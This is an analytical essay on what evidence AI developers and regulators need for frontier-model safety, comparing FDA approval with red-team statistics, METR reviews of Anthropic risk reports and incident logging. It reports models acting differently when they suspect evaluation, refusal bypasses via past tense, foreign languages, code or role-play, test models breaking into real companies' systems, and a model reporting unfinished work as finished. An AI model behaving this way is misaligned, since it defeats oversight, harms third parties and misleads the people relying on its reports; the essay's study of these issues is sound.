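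These conclusions are compatible. A reviewer can believe that a drug is harmless because the dose is tiny, and still think that the company's study could not have detected harm at a larger dose. A model's capability is like the dose, and it rises with almost every release. A "low" risk rating that rests on limited capability therefore needs new evidence each time, and METR's trouble finding tasks hard enough for Mythos 5 suggests that this evidence will get harder to produce.

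Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR published the review on 20 October, more than three months after the date the risk report covered.

Models also often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

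### What a clean red-team result can prove

Suppose a red team sends a model 520 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for treating such a result as evidence about real use. *Statistical sufficiency* means the test is large enough to detect a difference that matters. *Distributional validity* means the test requests resemble those the model will receive after release. *Structural generalisation* means the model avoids the harm itself and hasn't just learned to refuse certain wordings.

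For the statistical condition, Kaur compares two possibilities: that a model does harm at some rate *p*, or at half that rate. A clean run of *n* independent requests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

The table assumes that the evaluator initially considers the two rates equally likely. A run of 520 matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. The last column gives the length of the clean run needed to cut the odds a hundredfold. A regulator starting from even odds would want that much evidence if it thought releasing a dangerous model was 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay.

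| Higher harm rate | Chance of the higher rate after 520 clean requests | Clean requests needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 92,097 |

So a test of a given size that finds no harm is strong evidence about a common harm but almost no evidence about a rare one, as the 3/*n* rule also suggests. The numbers in the last column fall by about half if the alternative is a model that never does the harm, which is arguably a fairer comparison than one that does it half as often. But 46,000 requests is still more than 20 times the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed.

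Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of experts succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that team fails in a single campaign, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. To interpret a failure, evaluators therefore need to know the attackers' success rate against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. They also have to count 100 prompts that build on one another as one campaign, not 100 tests.

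Measuring that success rate requires a positive control, a model that testers already know has the dangerous ability. If the red team can't bring the ability out of that model, its failure with the new one is little evidence that the new model lacks it. This is the same idea as planting errors in a physician's review queue. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the results.

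The evidence on the other conditions is more mixed. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and a similar set resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. But those messages came from ordinary use, and attackers' messages may look much more like the test sets. No large public collection of attackers' messages exists to check this. Structural generalisation sometimes fails, since attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play.

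Kaur proposes four reforms. Developers would register their harm categories, target rates and decision rules before testing. They would publish the claim that their results support, instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs. Independent bodies would keep some test sets secret, and independent evaluators would judge whether a test's design suits the claim. The reporting reform would take little effort. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its old Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

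### The case for approval before release

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed adapting FDA oversight to foundation models. Before release, developers of the riskiest models would have to prove to a regulator that the models were safe enough, and industry fees would help keep the regulator independent. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, credited the FDA's demands with helping to create a field of knowledge about drugs, because companies had to produce information they would otherwise have had little reason to gather.

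METR's review illustrates what an approval requirement would add. Its reviewers thought the model was probably safe but that the file did not show it. A company that sent the FDA such a file for a high-risk device would have to do more work before selling the device, but Anthropic had no such obligation.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they describe approval regulation as a licence that depends on required experiments, and say it fits frontier AI badly in several ways. The product is hard to define, and nobody can yet assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms. Risks can spread from one company or user to others, and many actors share the work of building and using a model. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval outright, and expect better tests and experience with other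 rules to ease some of these problems.

The political objection is simpler. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN. Companies also want room to revise their own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility. There are good reasons to revise a bad threshold, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it as a model approaches it.

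The closest things to an approval system in Congress in 2026 have been the proposed Frontier Act and a leaked variation on it that Anthropic drafted. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's version was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and objected to how much state law it would override. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. If that reading is right, the draft reverses the FDA's approach, in which the government can withhold approval unless the company convinces it.

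In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outsiders produce and publish far more evidence. AI Now's history partly answers this objection, since the FDA did not wait for perfect methods. But an agency that had to approve or refuse models today would be making judgement calls about misalignment, and the public might take its approval as a much stronger assurance. An approval rule would be easier to defend for biological and cyber hazards, where testers can at least specify the dangerous ability.

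### How a frontier model differs from a device

**Intended use.** A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous whatever its developer says it is for. For these hazards, a regulator can start from a list of harms without having to establish objective intent. But the regulator can't wait until a model goes on sale. Anthropic's report covers an unnamed "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company planned to use only internally, according to Mowshowitz. A rule requiring approval before sale would not cover Model 2, even though a misaligned model inside an AI company could cause some of the worst harms on Anthropic's list. METR (2026) considers it much more promising to assess a whole company periodically than to assess one model when it goes on sale.

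**Measurable endpoints.** The Kenyan trial could count treatment failures within 14 days. AI developers have to judge catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happens, so they measure warning signs, and even a numerical one can be disputed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold,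 based on what it expected from future models.

Researchers can't create a control group by randomising whether the world has a frontier model. But they can run uplift trials, which randomise volunteers to attempt a step in weapons planning with or without the model's help, and they can use positive controls. The comparator needs care, because if every developer had to show only that it added little to its rivals' risk, all of them could pass while the total risk kept rising. Similarly, quality can slip when each version of a medical tool only has to match the one before. Anthropic considers both the absolute risk and the risk it adds given that other companies exist.

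An average failure rate is a reasonable pass mark for a tool that renews prescriptions, because patients don't usually try to make it harm them, but it is a poor one for safeguards against help with weapons, because attackers search for a request that works. If a safeguard fails in one attempt out of 10,000, an ordinary user will probably never see it fail, but someone who can make 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. For weapons, evaluators therefore need to know how much effort and skill it takes to get past the safeguard.

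A developer that hosts its own model can switch off a version within hours, which is easier than recalling a medical implant. Once it publishes the model's weights, it can't get back the copies others have downloaded. A staged release is therefore a much weaker safeguard for an open-weight model, and most of the evidence has to be gathered before release.

Drug companies keep secrets from the public but must show their data to the FDA. Frontier model evaluators see what the developer shares and publish what it permits. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That may be a legitimate reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a public authority with the staff to understand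 it.

### Which standards transfer?

Preset criteria transfer well, provided someone other than the developer controls changes to them. They can already affect decisions. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed that it had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic, by contrast, applied its thresholds for automated research and biological weapons in an August report and explained in the same report that it had reworded both.

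Independent testing also carries over, but to judge misalignment the tester needs to see training records, monitoring logs and the company's own doubts, as well as the finished product. The tester also shouldn't depend on the developer for its income, which favours the Ada Lovelace Institute's idea of compulsory fees over contracts that a company can decline to renew.

Change control for frontier models needs to cover more triggers than it does for devices. Developers should run fresh tests after a new training run, and also when they give a model new tools, use it more widely inside the company or alter a safeguard. Safeguards can also fail without anyone changing them. Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had missed for 11 months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

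Incident reporting could work better for frontier models than it does for medical devices because developers log much of what their models do, but someone has to search those logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models getting into real companies' systems. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the 15 days start at discovery. The law's definition also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so break-ins during a test might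 not count. A better rule would cover near misses and require developers to search their logs regularly.

Other parts of device regulation should not carry over to frontier models. Intended use is the wrong trigger for regulating general hazards, checking a model only when it is sold is too late, and no trial can use a catastrophe as its endpoint.

### Two layers of evidence

A sensible scheme would have two layers. In the first, the developer would provide evidence about the model's general hazards: whether it can give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, whether it deceives or evades control, and whether its safeguards withstand skilled attackers. This evidence would also cover the developer's internal use of the model, and the developer would renew it at fixed intervals and after major changes. In the second, whoever gives the model a high-stakes role would provide evidence that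 it performs well enough in that role, with the users and supervision it will have there. The EU's AI Act already has roughly this structure, with duties for general-purpose models alongside those for high-risk systems.

Neither layer can replace the other. A model that is useless to a terrorist could still tell a patient having a heart attack to wait until morning. A trial with 5,000 patients could show that a chest-pain tool gives excellent advice without revealing that its underlying model can break into the hospital's network.

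The developer would test general hazards once for all the products built on the model, which would avoid the cost of repeating those tests for each product. A small company that builds an insulin tool would cite the developer's file, as device makers could with the FDA's proposed master files. It could then spend its own money on testing the tool and wouldn't need to hire experts in biological weapons.

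Passing evidence between the layers is harder than dividing the work. If the insulin company retrains the model and weakens its safeguards, the developer's file no longer describes it, and the company should have to repeat the affected tests. Some general findings also matter much more in some roles than others. A tendency to report unfinished work as finished may be a nuisance in a drafting tool, but in a system that renews prescriptions on its own, it could mean the kidney test was never done. The clinic needs to know about that tendency before deciding what to test.
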